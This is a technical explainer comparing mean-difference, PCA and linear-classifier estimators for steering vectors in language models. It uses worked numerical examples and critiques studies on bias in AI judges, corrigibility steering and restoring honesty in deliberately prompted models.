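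The average square along the shift has to exceed only the noise variance in the widest single direction, so a large total amount of noise is not necessarily a problem. In the earlier example with 4,096 noisy coordinates and a shift of length 10, the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, while the average square along the shift is 100 + 1. PCA without subtracting the mean therefore finds the shift if there are enough pairs. After subtracting the mean, the variance is 1 in every direction, including along the shift, and the first component depends on random variation in the sample.

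Nunes also works out the case where all the vectors have length one and scatter evenly around the mean direction. The mean direction is then the first principal component of uncentred PCA if the vectors' average squared cosine with it exceeds one divided by the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, this is a cosine of only about 0.016. Evenly spread noise therefore rarely prevents uncentred PCA from finding the mean direction, but noise concentrated along one direction can.

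Multiple-choice contrast pairs could easily have noise of this kind. Panickssery and colleagues balanced the answer letters so that the effect of the letter would cancel in the mean. Suppose the concept shifts the activation by (2, 0), and the letter adds (0, 3) when A is the target answer and (0, −3) when B is. The difference vectors are then (2, 3) and (2, −3) in equal numbers, and their mean is (2, 0), the concept's shift. But M is diagonal with entries 4 and 9, so PCA returns (0, 1), the direction of the letter, even though the letters are balanced. Subtracting the mean or reversing half the pairs doesn't change this result.

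A faulty pair causes a different failure. With (2, 10) included, the example gives

M = (4, 4; 4, 20.4)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The leading eigenvector is about (0.22, 0.97), which is the 77° in the table. The mean of these vectors points at 45° and the geometric median at 0°, so the outlier moves PCA further than either. PCA works with products of entries, which grow with the square of a vector's length, and the faulty vector contributes 104 of the total squared length of 122. The result lies between the mean direction and the direction of greatest variance, at 90°. *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* describes uncentred components in general as such a combination, with a tendency towards the mean.

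Scaling every difference vector to length one before PCA would limit this damage. In the example, it reduces the component's angle from 77° to about 5°. It would not help with the letters, whose difference vectors all have the same length already.

### Sign and length

PCA does not determine the sign of the direction. The vectors w and −w give the same average squared projection, so software may return either. If it returns the wrong one, adding the vector to an AI judge's activations would raise the scores it is meant to lower.

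Xu, Mei and colleagues choose the sign of the component v by comparing the two groups' average positions along it. They replace v with −v if the examples with the concept have the lower average. For paired data, the gap between the two averages is v·μ, so the rule picks whichever of v and −v is closer to the mean difference μ. PCA therefore needs the mean difference to fix the sign, even when that difference was subtracted before finding the component.

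The sign rule works when the component is nearly parallel to the shift, but it cannot choose a sign when the two are perpendicular. For the four sound vectors with the mean subtracted, v = (0, 1) and v·μ = 0, so neither sign is right. With the faulty vector included, v·μ is 2, and the faulty pair alone determines the sign. The rule also picks the wrong sign if more than half the labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues state a stricter condition, that v·d is positive for every difference taken in the intended order and negative for every reversed one. PCA does not guarantee this for individual pairs.

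PCA also discards the size of the shift. Multiplying all the difference vectors by ten leaves the component unchanged but makes the mean difference ten times as long. This size is easy to recover, since v·μ is the average shift along the component, but researchers usually search for a steering strength instead. Siddique and colleagues tried strengths between −2 and 2 on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The best average value was 1.6, which raised accuracy on their bias questions by 13.6% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 3.8%. Lin and colleagues used strengths of up to 16 on other models.

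Searching a narrow range of multipliers can put PCA at a disadvantage. Im and Li chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for every method. Their PCA vectors had length 1, so they could move an activation by at most 3, whereas the mean difference vector could move it by up to three times that vector's length. If the mean difference was much longer than 1, some of PCA's poor results in their tests may come from moving the activations too little rather than from a poor direction.

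### Does PCA miss the concept?

Im and Li argue that PCA can miss the concept. In their illustration, every pair differs by the same vector v*. The mean difference recovers v*, but they say the first principal component is undefined because identical vectors have no variance. This holds only if PCA subtracts the mean. Without subtraction, M equals v*v*ᵀ, and the first component is the direction of v*. The illustration is therefore an argument against subtracting the mean, which the version defined by Siddique and colleagues does not do.

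Im and Li also report that PCA failed on real data for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. When they plotted the activations along each steering vector, the mean difference and the classifier separated the two groups of answers, but the PCA vectors did not. The groups differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector. Im and Li attribute this to the direction of greatest variance not matching the direction of the behaviour. Their pairs end in an answer letter, so the letter may have varied most. In that case, not subtracting the mean before PCA might not have helped.

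Other results show that PCA can find a useful direction. Lin and colleagues' vector made answers shorter when added and longer when subtracted, and at a strength of −4 it raised average accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. In Xu, Mei and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, PCA scored 62.7% on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, compared with 56.8% for the mean difference. On a smaller Qwen model, PCA scored slightly lower than the mean difference.

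The judges are the clearest counterexample. Xu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between the mean and the PCA vector, in the same comparison where the mean and the geometric median had a similarity of 0.98. A similarity of 0.94 is an angle of about 20 degrees, so the PCA vector clearly did not miss the shift.

This agreement is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether they subtracted the mean. Their implementation notes apply the word "centered" to the mean, the geometric median and PCA, although it cannot be literally true of the mean. The word can be read in two ways.

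On one reading, they did not subtract the mean difference. "Centered" might refer to subtracting each pair's unbiased activation from its biased one, which is how they form the difference vectors. PCA would then return the leading direction of M with the mean still included. A cosine of 0.94 would be unsurprising and would mainly show that the average shift is large compared with the variation around it in any one direction.

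On the other reading, they subtracted the mean for PCA only, and their notes separately say that PCA used "the centered matrix". Subtracting the mean removes the μμᵀ term, so the first component can lie close to the mean's direction only if the shifts vary mainly in size along that direction. For example, changing only the first coordinates of the four sound vectors could give (1, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 0). The mean is still (2, 0), but the variance is now 1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so PCA returns (1, 0) even after subtraction. For a judge, the reviewer note would have to push the activation in much the same direction for every answer, but further for some answers than for others. That is plausible, since the pairs they used include any drop in score of two points or more.

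The second reading would make the 0.94 more interesting, because nothing in the calculation pushes the component towards the mean direction. A separate analysis, in which Xu and colleagues measure how many directions the bias occupies, gives this reading some support. They explicitly use the centred covariance, whose first component holds 39% to 47% of the variance, and treat that component as "the bias direction". On the first reading, this would be a different vector from the one they used for steering. The first reading is supported by the fact that a single sentence describes the input to all three estimators, and two of them make no sense on data with the mean removed. Computing the component both ways on the same difference vectors would settle the question.

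A method that needs both the average shift and the variation around it can estimate them separately. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) does this for concepts that shift activations differently in different contexts. It clusters the source and target activations separately, takes the vectors from source clusters to target clusters, and uses their weighted mean as the common shift. It then subtracts this mean from the vectors, applies PCA to the residuals, and uses the resulting components to adjust the shift for each input.

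## Directions from linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives each activation h a score, w·h + b, and predicts the activation's group from the sign of the score. The boundary is where the score is zero. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and is the direction used for steering.

A classifier does not use the pairing, so the variation between questions is not subtracted out. Training instead finds weights that cancel this variation, which can turn the weight vector w away from the mean difference.

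### What each classifier optimises

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and fits w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin, the distance to the nearest examples. Real groups often overlap, so the usual version gives each example the loss max(0, 1 − t(w·h + b)), where t is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and adds a penalty on the length of w. An example far enough on its own side has zero loss, so only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine w.

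Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) compares the gap between the groups with the spread inside them. Let δ be the difference between the two group means, and let Σ now be the covariance of the activations within the groups (for PCA, it was the covariance of the difference vectors). LDA maximises

J(w) = (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the group means along w, and the denominator is the variance within the groups along w. At the maximum, the gradient of J is zero, which gives

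Σw = [(wᵀΣw)/(w·δ)] δ

The factor in square brackets is a single number, so Σw must be parallel to δ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives the LDA direction:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula and steers with the resulting direction. Sadeghi and Becker note that no other score separates the two groups better if both are normally distributed with the same covariance. In that case, logistic regression would find the same direction given unlimited data.

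LDA and the mean difference give the same direction only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves this and also shows that the cosine similarity between the two directions is at least 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of Σ's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The cosine is therefore always positive, but when κ is large the bound is close to zero and guarantees little more than that.

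Xu and colleagues computed all three classifier directions for their AI judges. Each classifier separated the baseline activations from only those biased activations that lay unusually far from the baseline, so the classifiers and the mean difference used slightly different examples.

### Cancelling shared noise

Suppose that the reviewer note raises the first coordinate of an activation by 1 and leaves the second alone, while the length of the answer affects both coordinates. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within the groups, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

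δ = (1, 0), Σ = (1, 0.8; 0.8, 1), Σ⁻¹ = (1, −0.8; −0.8, 1)/0.36

and the LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8). Its cosine similarity with δ is 1/√1.64 = 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees.

The second coordinate contains no information about the note, yet it gets a weight of −0.8, because it does contain information about the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of the effect of answer length. The variance of the result is

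1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

so its standard deviation is 0.6, while the gap between the groups is still 1. The groups are now 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.00 along δ. With normally distributed activations and a threshold halfway between the groups, the share of correct classifications rises from 69% to 80%.

Adding this direction to an activation changes both coordinates. Raising the first by 1 means adding (1, −0.8), which lowers the second by 0.8. The note never lowers the second coordinate, and answer length moves both coordinates up or down together. Among answers that carry the note and have a first coordinate of 1, the second coordinate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The steered activation's second coordinate is therefore 1.3 standard deviations below that average. Adding δ instead would have put the activation exactly at the average for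 such answers.

Noise that is uncorrelated with the concept's coordinate does not cause this problem. In the multiple-choice example, where PCA failed because of the answer letter, the letter adds a large variance to the second coordinate within both groups but no correlation with the first. Σ is then diagonal, and LDA returns (1, 0), the direction of the concept. Unlike PCA, which favours directions of high variance, LDA gives less weight to directions with high variance within the groups.

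The LDA direction also depends on the units of the coordinates. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, the same data have δ = (10, 0) and Σ = (100, 8; 8, 1). The LDA direction becomes (1, −8), and its cosine with δ falls from 0.78 to 0.12. The separation is still 1.67 standard deviations, because rescaling a coordinate does not change the information in it. But when used as a steering vector, the direction now moves activations almost entirely along a coordinate that the note does not affect. This could happen in models where a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. Scaling all coordinates to the same variance before training reduces the problem, but *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) observes that researchers commonly skip this step.

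### Reading a signal and producing it

Neuroscientists faced this problem before language-model researchers did. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from recordings, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each recording channel. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel leaves the brain signal. The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who used the filter to locate brain activity could cut in the wrong place, but the filter is the right tool for controlling a device with brain activity.

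A filter can even give most of its weight to a channel with no signal. In another of their examples, the group means differ only in the first channel, but LDA returns the weights (1, 2) because of the noise. These weights raise the correlation between the score and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also prove how to convert one into the other. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, both groups together. With two equally large groups, Σₓ = Σ + δδᵀ/4, so for the reviewer note

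Σₓw = (1.25, 0.8; 0.8, 1)(1, −0.8) = (0.61, 0)

which is the direction of δ. This is no accident. For LDA the pattern is always the mean difference, so anyone who trains an LDA classifier and then converts its weights could have subtracted the two means in the first place. The equivalence is not exact for regularised classifiers or for other loss functions.

Steering adds something to an activation, so the pattern seems to be the right choice. The pattern also has a practical advantage because it is more stable. In real recordings, Haufe and colleagues often obtained quite different filters from the same person in the same session, while the patterns changed fairly little. In one set of brain-wave recordings, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with what a single source in the brain would produce, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

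A pattern can still include features other than the intended concept. The conversion removes only the weights that cancelled noise, so the percent sign in the reviewer note remains in the pattern because it is part of the mean difference.

Pahde and colleagues measured how much filters and patterns differ in image classifiers. They added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on some photographs of skin lesions, so they could compute exactly how each addition changed the activations. They then compared an SVM direction with the difference of group means at all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets. The difference of means matched the true change in activation more closely, although the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

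The second result is less surprising given how the paper measures agreement. It takes the average cosine with the change in each individual image, and a vector close to the average of those changes will nearly always score well. The result shows that the mean difference recovers what the concept does to activations, but it does not show the effect on the network's output.

### From the mean difference to the classifier

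How far a classifier direction departs from the mean difference depends partly on how long and how freely the classifier trains. Im and Li prove that logistic regression begins at the mean difference. Training usually starts from w = 0, where every example gets a probability of ½. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the average of (y − p)h, where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. With equally large groups and a step size of η, the first step gives

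w = η × average of (y − ½)h = (η/4)δ

This holds only if the groups are balanced. Let m be the point halfway between the group means. If 60% of the examples have the concept, the average becomes 0.1m + 0.25δ. Activations often share a large common part, and if m is ten times as long as δ, the first step mostly follows m. Subtracting the overall average from all activations beforehand fixes this.

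After the first step, y − p is small for examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence and close to 1 or −1 for those it gets badly wrong. Later steps therefore depend mostly on difficult examples, including any mislabeled ones. Im and Li trained for 1,000 steps and warn that w can then move well away from the mean difference, especially with few examples.

Regularisation, a penalty on long weight vectors, holds it back. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², training settles where λw equals the average of (y − p)h. A large λ keeps w short, so every p stays near ½ and

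w ≈ δ/(4λ)

which is again the direction of the mean difference. LDA has a similar control. Sadeghi and Becker replace Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix, so that λ adds the same variance in every direction. The table shows what this does to the reviewer-note example.

| λ | Direction | Cosine with δ | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 1.67 |
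| 0.25 | (1, −0.64) | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A little regularisation barely reduces separation, and by λ = 1 it already removes about half of the sideways push. Some evidence suggests that an intermediate direction can steer better than either extreme. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that such a direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference at the same side effect on neutral text. The gain shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

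Real activations have thousands of coordinates, usually more than there are examples, and LDA then needs some regularisation. With 800 activations of 4,096 numbers each, the estimated Σ has no variance in at least 3,298 perpendicular directions. It therefore has no inverse, and J is infinite along any of those directions in which the group means differ. As λ shrinks towards zero, the LDA direction approaches the part of δ that lies outside all the variation observed within the groups. That part depends heavily on which examples were sampled.

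Logistic regression has a similar problem. With fewer examples than coordinates, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training data is then no evidence that the classifier has found the concept, and only accuracy on new examples can show that. Without a penalty on their size, the weights also grow without limit during training, because larger weights make the correct labels more probable. Their direction approaches that of the widest-margin boundary, which is the one the SVM finds. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier directions trained on little data varied with the regularisation strength and even with the random seed.

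### The shortest path across the boundary

There is a geometric argument for steering with the perpendicular. Suppose an activation lies on one side of a flat boundary and we want it on the other. If w has length one and the boundary is at w·h = c, a step in a direction q of length one reaches it after a distance of

|c − w·h| / |w·q|

The denominator is the cosine between w and q. It is largest when q = w, so the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. In the reviewer-note example, moving from the average clean activation to the boundary halfway between the groups takes a step of 0.39 along w and 0.50 along δ. If smaller changes to the activation do less damage to the output, moving along the classifier direction w should do less damage than moving along δ.

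Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, give a proof of this kind, although they use it to defend the mean difference. They compute the mean difference from a model's own fine-tuning data and prove that it is perpendicular to the boundary, and so the shortest way across, under two assumptions:

- **Shape.** The activations form a cloud whose levels of equal density are ellipsoids.
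- **Boundary.** A flat boundary separates the two groups perfectly, and it is perpendicular to one of the principal axes of that cloud.

Under these assumptions the cloud is symmetric around the axis. The off-axis components cancel in each group's average, so both means lie on the axis and their difference runs along it. The reviewer-note example breaks the second assumption. The groups overlap and (1, −0.8) is not a principal axis of the data, so the perpendicular and the mean difference point in different directions.

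Bodin and colleagues define a "more effective" direction as one that needs a smaller displacement to cross the boundary. Their experiments compare data sources and always use the mean difference, so they do not test whether the direction with the shortest path to the boundary steers the model best.

How much a step disturbs the activations depends on its direction as well as its Euclidean length. A step of 0.39 could be small in a direction where activations vary a lot and large in one where they hardly vary. Measuring a step v as √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) accounts for this, because it counts distance in standard deviations and takes correlations into account. The shortest path across the LDA boundary then runs along Σw, which is the direction of the mean difference δ because w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ. In the example, the path measures 0.83 along δ and 0.87 along w, so by this measure moving along the mean difference disturbs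 the activations slightly less.

A more basic problem is that the boundary is part of the researcher's classifier. Nothing in the model has to change when an activation crosses it, and a judge's score can move gradually with no boundary at all. For small steps, the effect depends on the gradient g of the output, which records how fast the output changes with each coordinate of the activation. Adding αv changes the output by about α(g·v), so a v of fixed length changes the output most when it points along g. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from such gradients in a network that generates particle collisions. They could set the mass of the Z boson in its output anywhere from about 80 to 105 GeV (the real value is 91) while the rest of the mass spectrum stayed mostly the same.

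Either estimator could give the better steering direction, depending on the gradient g. If the judge's score depends only on the first coordinate, g = (1, 0), and a step of length one changes the score by 1 along δ and by 0.78 along w. But the later layers receive the same noise as the classifier, and training may have given them weights that cancel it. If they compute the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second, then g = (1, −0.8), and a step of the same length changes the score by 1 along δ and by 1.28 along w. Steering with the classifier's weights then works better, because they resemble the model's own.

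Classifier directions beat a mean-based direction in at least one case. *How Language Models Choose Sides* trained a separate logistic regression for each of four conflicts between instructions, such as JSON against plain text, and averaged the four directions. Steering with the average reached 0.530 on the paper's measure of control, compared with 0.156 for the mean-based direction, and none of the four alone accounted for the gain. Steering with the direction from a single classifier trained on all the conflicts together did badly, and at one setting 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Perhaps averaging cancelled the weights specific to each conflict, while the joint classifier kept them.

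### Length and threshold

The length of w is not a useful steering strength. It reflects how sharply the classifier's probability changes near the boundary, and so depends on the regularisation and the training time. The mean difference has a natural length, the average distance between the groups, whereas a classifier direction needs one from outside. Researchers have used several:

- Li and colleagues, and later Im and Li, use the standard deviation of the activations along w.
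- Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use the gap between the group means along w.
- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses 5% of the average length of an activation.
- Xu and colleagues set the length to one and search for α.

The choice of length can affect a comparison between estimators. In the reviewer-note example, δ has length 1, but the gap between the groups along w is only 0.78 and the standard deviation within the groups is 0.47. Im and Li found that their classifier direction for corrigibility was similar to the mean difference but much shorter, and they attributed its weaker results to its shorter length. A wider search for α might have improved those results somewhat.

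A classifier's b term also gives a threshold that we can use to decide when to steer. In the three-number example, where a threshold of 7 separated the two activations, we can leave the clean one unchanged and reflect the other across the boundary. Its projection then goes from 9.6 to 2 × 7 − 9.6 = 4.4, close to the clean value of 4.6.

Herbster and colleagues do this for every token. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be deceptive or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. One method reflects a token's activation if it falls on the wrong side of the logistic-regression boundary, and another moves it to a fixed target on the right side. Both restored much of the intended behaviour, as uniform steering did, but they preserved general abilities better and caused less repetition in long conversations.

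The advantage there comes from steering selectively, since all three methods used the same direction. A threshold along the mean difference could also decide when to steer, but it would make more errors when the noise is correlated. One could also use the classifier to decide when to steer and the mean difference to do the steering. Sadeghi and Becker tried a version of this, pushing models towards "I don't know" only on questions that their probe flagged as ones the model could not answer. This protected correct answers, but it met the standard they had set in advance only in Qwen. That standard was to keep at least 80% of the benefit on uncertain errors with at most half of the unnecessary abstentions.

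### A direction that worked in only one of two sibling models

A classifier direction can still be useful for detection in a model where it no longer steers behavior. Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, studied cognitive biases such as base-rate neglect, where people ignore how common something is. They wrote 470 test items, each with a tempting wrong answer, and compared two models with the same architecture. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on the outputs of a larger model that reasons at length before answering.

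For the three kinds of bias to which the models were most vulnerable, they trained a linear probe on activations from before the model starts its answer and added its direction throughout generation. In the instruction-tuned model, the share of tempting wrong answers rose steadily from 31% to 69% as the strength α went from 5 to −5, with no incoherent outputs. In the reasoning model, they tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. At layer 31, the share changed by at most 5 points over the whole range of α and did not vary consistently with it.

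The reasoning model still chose the tempting answer on 25.5% of all items, compared with 33.2% for the other model, and it remained highly vulnerable to base-rate neglect and to the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone). A linear probe could also still detect the distinction in its activations.

Liu and Sreedhar steered the reasoning model with one fixed direction at a fixed scale. In some follow-up tests, the change in the model's predictions on the prompt was close to zero, so the steering may have been too weak. They do not claim that the model resists steering altogether. Steering might still work with a strength calibrated to the model, a direction that changes as the reasoning proceeds, or an intervention at many layers.

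## How closely the estimated directions agree

Xu and colleagues estimated six directions for each bias in an AI judge and measured the angles between them. The mean, the geometric median and PCA gave directions within about 22 degrees of one another, and the three classifiers gave directions within about 25 degrees. The angles between these two groups were about 50 to 57 degrees. Xu and colleagues take these results as evidence that independent methods found a common axis. However, the two groups used different examples, so the angles between them reflect differences in the data as well as in the method.

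### Questions, cues and judges

The study starts with 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine benchmarks (standard question sets), on subjects from school arithmetic to biomedical research. One of six models, picked at random, answered each question. Xu and colleagues then made 14 altered versions of every answer, a favourable and an unfavourable one for each of seven surface cues.

| Cue | Unfavourable version | Average change in score |
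|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | A note that most reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | A note that a known extremist provided it | −0.94 |
| Citations | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| Length | A shorter rewrite | −0.60 |
| Revision | A note that this is raw AI output nobody has reviewed | −0.57 |
| Source | "GPT-2:" in front of the answer | −0.38 |
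| Tone | An emotional rewrite | −0.07 |

Llama-3.1-8B did all the scoring and gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. Most favourable cues had little effect on the score. Only the note that someone had carefully revised the answer clearly raised it, by 0.77, while a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered it by 0.46. Human raters compared the altered and original answers for every cue except the source label, and found their quality equivalent to within 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

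Unfavourable cues lowered the average score from each of the seven judge models. Xu and colleagues recorded activations in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Most of their results, including all the cosines between estimators, are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

### What each estimator received

All six estimators used only pairs whose score had moved by at least two points in the expected direction. No cue changed the average score by that much, so these pairs moved more than the average pair for their cue. Answers that originally scored 1 or 2 cannot drop two points, so the pairs selected for unfavourable cues never include them.

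The mean, the geometric median and PCA took the difference vectors of the selected pairs as input. The classifiers instead took two groups of activations, one from the unaltered answers and one from altered answers that had lost at least two points and whose activations lay unusually far from the unaltered ones.

Xu and colleagues measured "far" by Mahalanobis distance:

√((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the unaltered activations. This is the measure from the previous section, which counts distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Suppose the unaltered activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Points that differ from the mean by (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from it in Euclidean distance, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four.

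The cutoff was the 90th percentile of the unaltered activations' distances, so 10% of those activations exceeded it, compared with 81% of the negatively biased activations at layer 25. Which activations exceed the cutoff depends partly on the method used to estimate Σ⁻¹. With 4,096 coordinates and at most 4,500 unaltered answers, the estimated inverse is very unstable without regularisation.

### The cosines at layer 25

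The table gives the average cosine similarity over three unfavourable cues: peer opinion, citations and revision.

| | Mean | Geometric median | PCA | LDA | Logistic regression | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Geometric median | 0.98 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| PCA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| LDA | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
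| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 |
| SVM | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1 |

Within each family every cosine is at least 0.91, and between the families they run from 0.55 to 0.65. A cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24 degrees, and 0.60 is about 53 degrees. (How surprising PCA's 0.94 is depends on whether Xu and colleagues subtracted the mean first, which is unclear.)

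If a direction has a cosine of 0.60 with the mean difference, a step of length one along it moves the activation 0.60 along the mean difference and 0.80 perpendicular to it, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Because the families differ this much, Xu and colleagues kept members of both for their steering experiments: the geometric median, PCA and logistic regression.

### What a cosine of 0.6 is worth

Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 = 0.016, or an angle of 89 degrees. A cosine of 0.60 is 38 times as large, so chance alone cannot explain it.

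But this is an easy standard to beat, because some agreement follows from the algebra. The LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ again the covariance within the groups, always has a positive cosine with the mean difference δ. Suppose we choose a vector r at random, add it to a copy of every unaltered activation, and ask both estimators to tell the copies from the originals. The mean difference is r and LDA gives Σ⁻¹r. In high dimension, r spreads its length almost evenly over all directions, and LDA divides each part by the variance in that direction. If a fifth of the directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 10, the cosine is about

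(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) / √(0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.61

These variances are invented, but they show that a vector with no meaning to the judge can produce the same agreement as the bias did. A cosine of 0.6 between the mean difference and LDA therefore depends on how the activations vary, and does not by itself show that the model has a special axis for bias.

Sampling noise gives another point of comparison, since even a single estimator returns different directions from different samples. The mean of n difference vectors equals the true shift μ plus an error. The error's average squared length is T/n, where T is the variance of the difference vectors summed over all coordinates. In high dimension, the errors from two separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ, so the two estimated means have a cosine of about

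‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + T/n)

In the earlier example, with a shift of length 10 and a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the cosine similarity between directions estimated from two independent samples is 0.71 with 100 pairs per sample and 0.92 with 500. Two researchers who each collected 100 pairs and used the same estimator would therefore get directions about 45 degrees apart.

Real data can be much less noisy than that. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled contrast pairs for Llama 2-7B-Chat. With 200 to 500 examples, the mean differences had cosines above 0.99 with one another, but with 5 to 30 examples they varied widely. Xu and colleagues resampled their own data and found cosines above 0.91 between classifier directions from the same model. Such resamples overstate stability somewhat because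 they share many examples, but sampling noise probably explains only a small part of a gap of more than 50 degrees.

Xu and colleagues also compared classifier directions between their three judge models. Because the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the researchers first projected them all to 1,024 dimensions. They then rotated the three sets to align the activations for 500 shared questions as closely as possible. For the same cue, directions from different models had cosines of 0.47 to 0.62. The classifier and mean-difference directions within one model therefore agree only about as well as classifier directions from two different models, or slightly better.

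### Depth and the number of dimensions

The agreement between LDA and logistic regression rises steadily with depth in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Layer | Cosine between LDA and logistic regression | Share of biased activations beyond the cutoff | Detection by logistic regression (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 32% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 48% | 0.94 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 62% | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 73% | 0.93 |
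| 25 | 0.91 | 81% | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.94 | 87% | 0.87 |

(The previous table has 0.95 at layer 25 instead of 0.91, probably because it averages over three cues, while this one pools all the negative ones.)

Xu and colleagues infer that the representation of bias settles onto a clear axis in the late layers. They think classifiers in the middle layers can still use superficial traces of the wording, which would explain why detection peaks there. They may be right, but the increase in training data could also produce the trend. The share of biased activations beyond the cutoff grows from 32% at layer 5 to 87% at layer 31, so the classifiers had more than twice as many biased examples at the later layer. With more examples, both classifiers estimate the noise more accurately and their directions come closer together. The trend also compares only two classifiers trained on the same two groups,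 so we can't infer from it whether classifiers approach the mean difference in later layers.

Xu and colleagues applied PCA to the difference vectors at layer 25, separately for each cue, to find how many dimensions each bias occupies. The first component explained 39% to 47% of the variance, the first three 71% to 79%, and the first five 83% to 89%. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, five components would explain about 0.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that each bias occupies a subspace of three to five dimensions, and that each estimator finds one direction within it.

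These shares of variance describe how the shift varies between answers. Xu and colleagues subtracted the mean before computing them, so they exclude the shift common to all the pairs. The raw activations in the same judge also show concentrated variance, so it is not specific to bias.

If each bias occupies only a few dimensions, the agreement between the families is less impressive. Two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of 1/√5 = 0.45 in a five-dimensional space, ignoring the sign, and 0.58 in a three-dimensional one. The observed cosines of 0.55 to 0.65 are far above chance in the full space of 4,096 dimensions, but barely above chance if both families choose directions inside the same small subspace. Xu and colleagues can reasonably claim that both families find the subspace, but they have much weaker evidence that both find the same axis in it.

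### How the choice of examples affects agreement

In their main text, Xu and colleagues write that the two families "converge on a common axis without sharing training signal". In an appendix, they suggest more cautiously that the families "capture distinct notions of bias direction". The cosines fit the second description better. Xu and colleagues also chose the examples for both families by the change in score, so the families do share a training signal.

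This selection can create a common component even for a cue that has no average effect on the score. Suppose rewording an answer moves the judge's score up or down at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If we keep only the pairs that dropped by at least two points, their average drop is about 2.4 points. Whatever lowered the score in those pairs becomes part of the mean difference. It also helps the classifiers separate the two groups, since one group contains only answers that lost points. Both families would then return directions that partly represent a lower score, whatever the cue was.

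The tone cue comes close to this case. It lowered the average score by only 0.07, but Xu and colleagues still selected pairs with large drops and analysed them as they did for the other cues. The resulting direction may reflect the judge's general sensitivity to rewording more than any bias against emotional writing.

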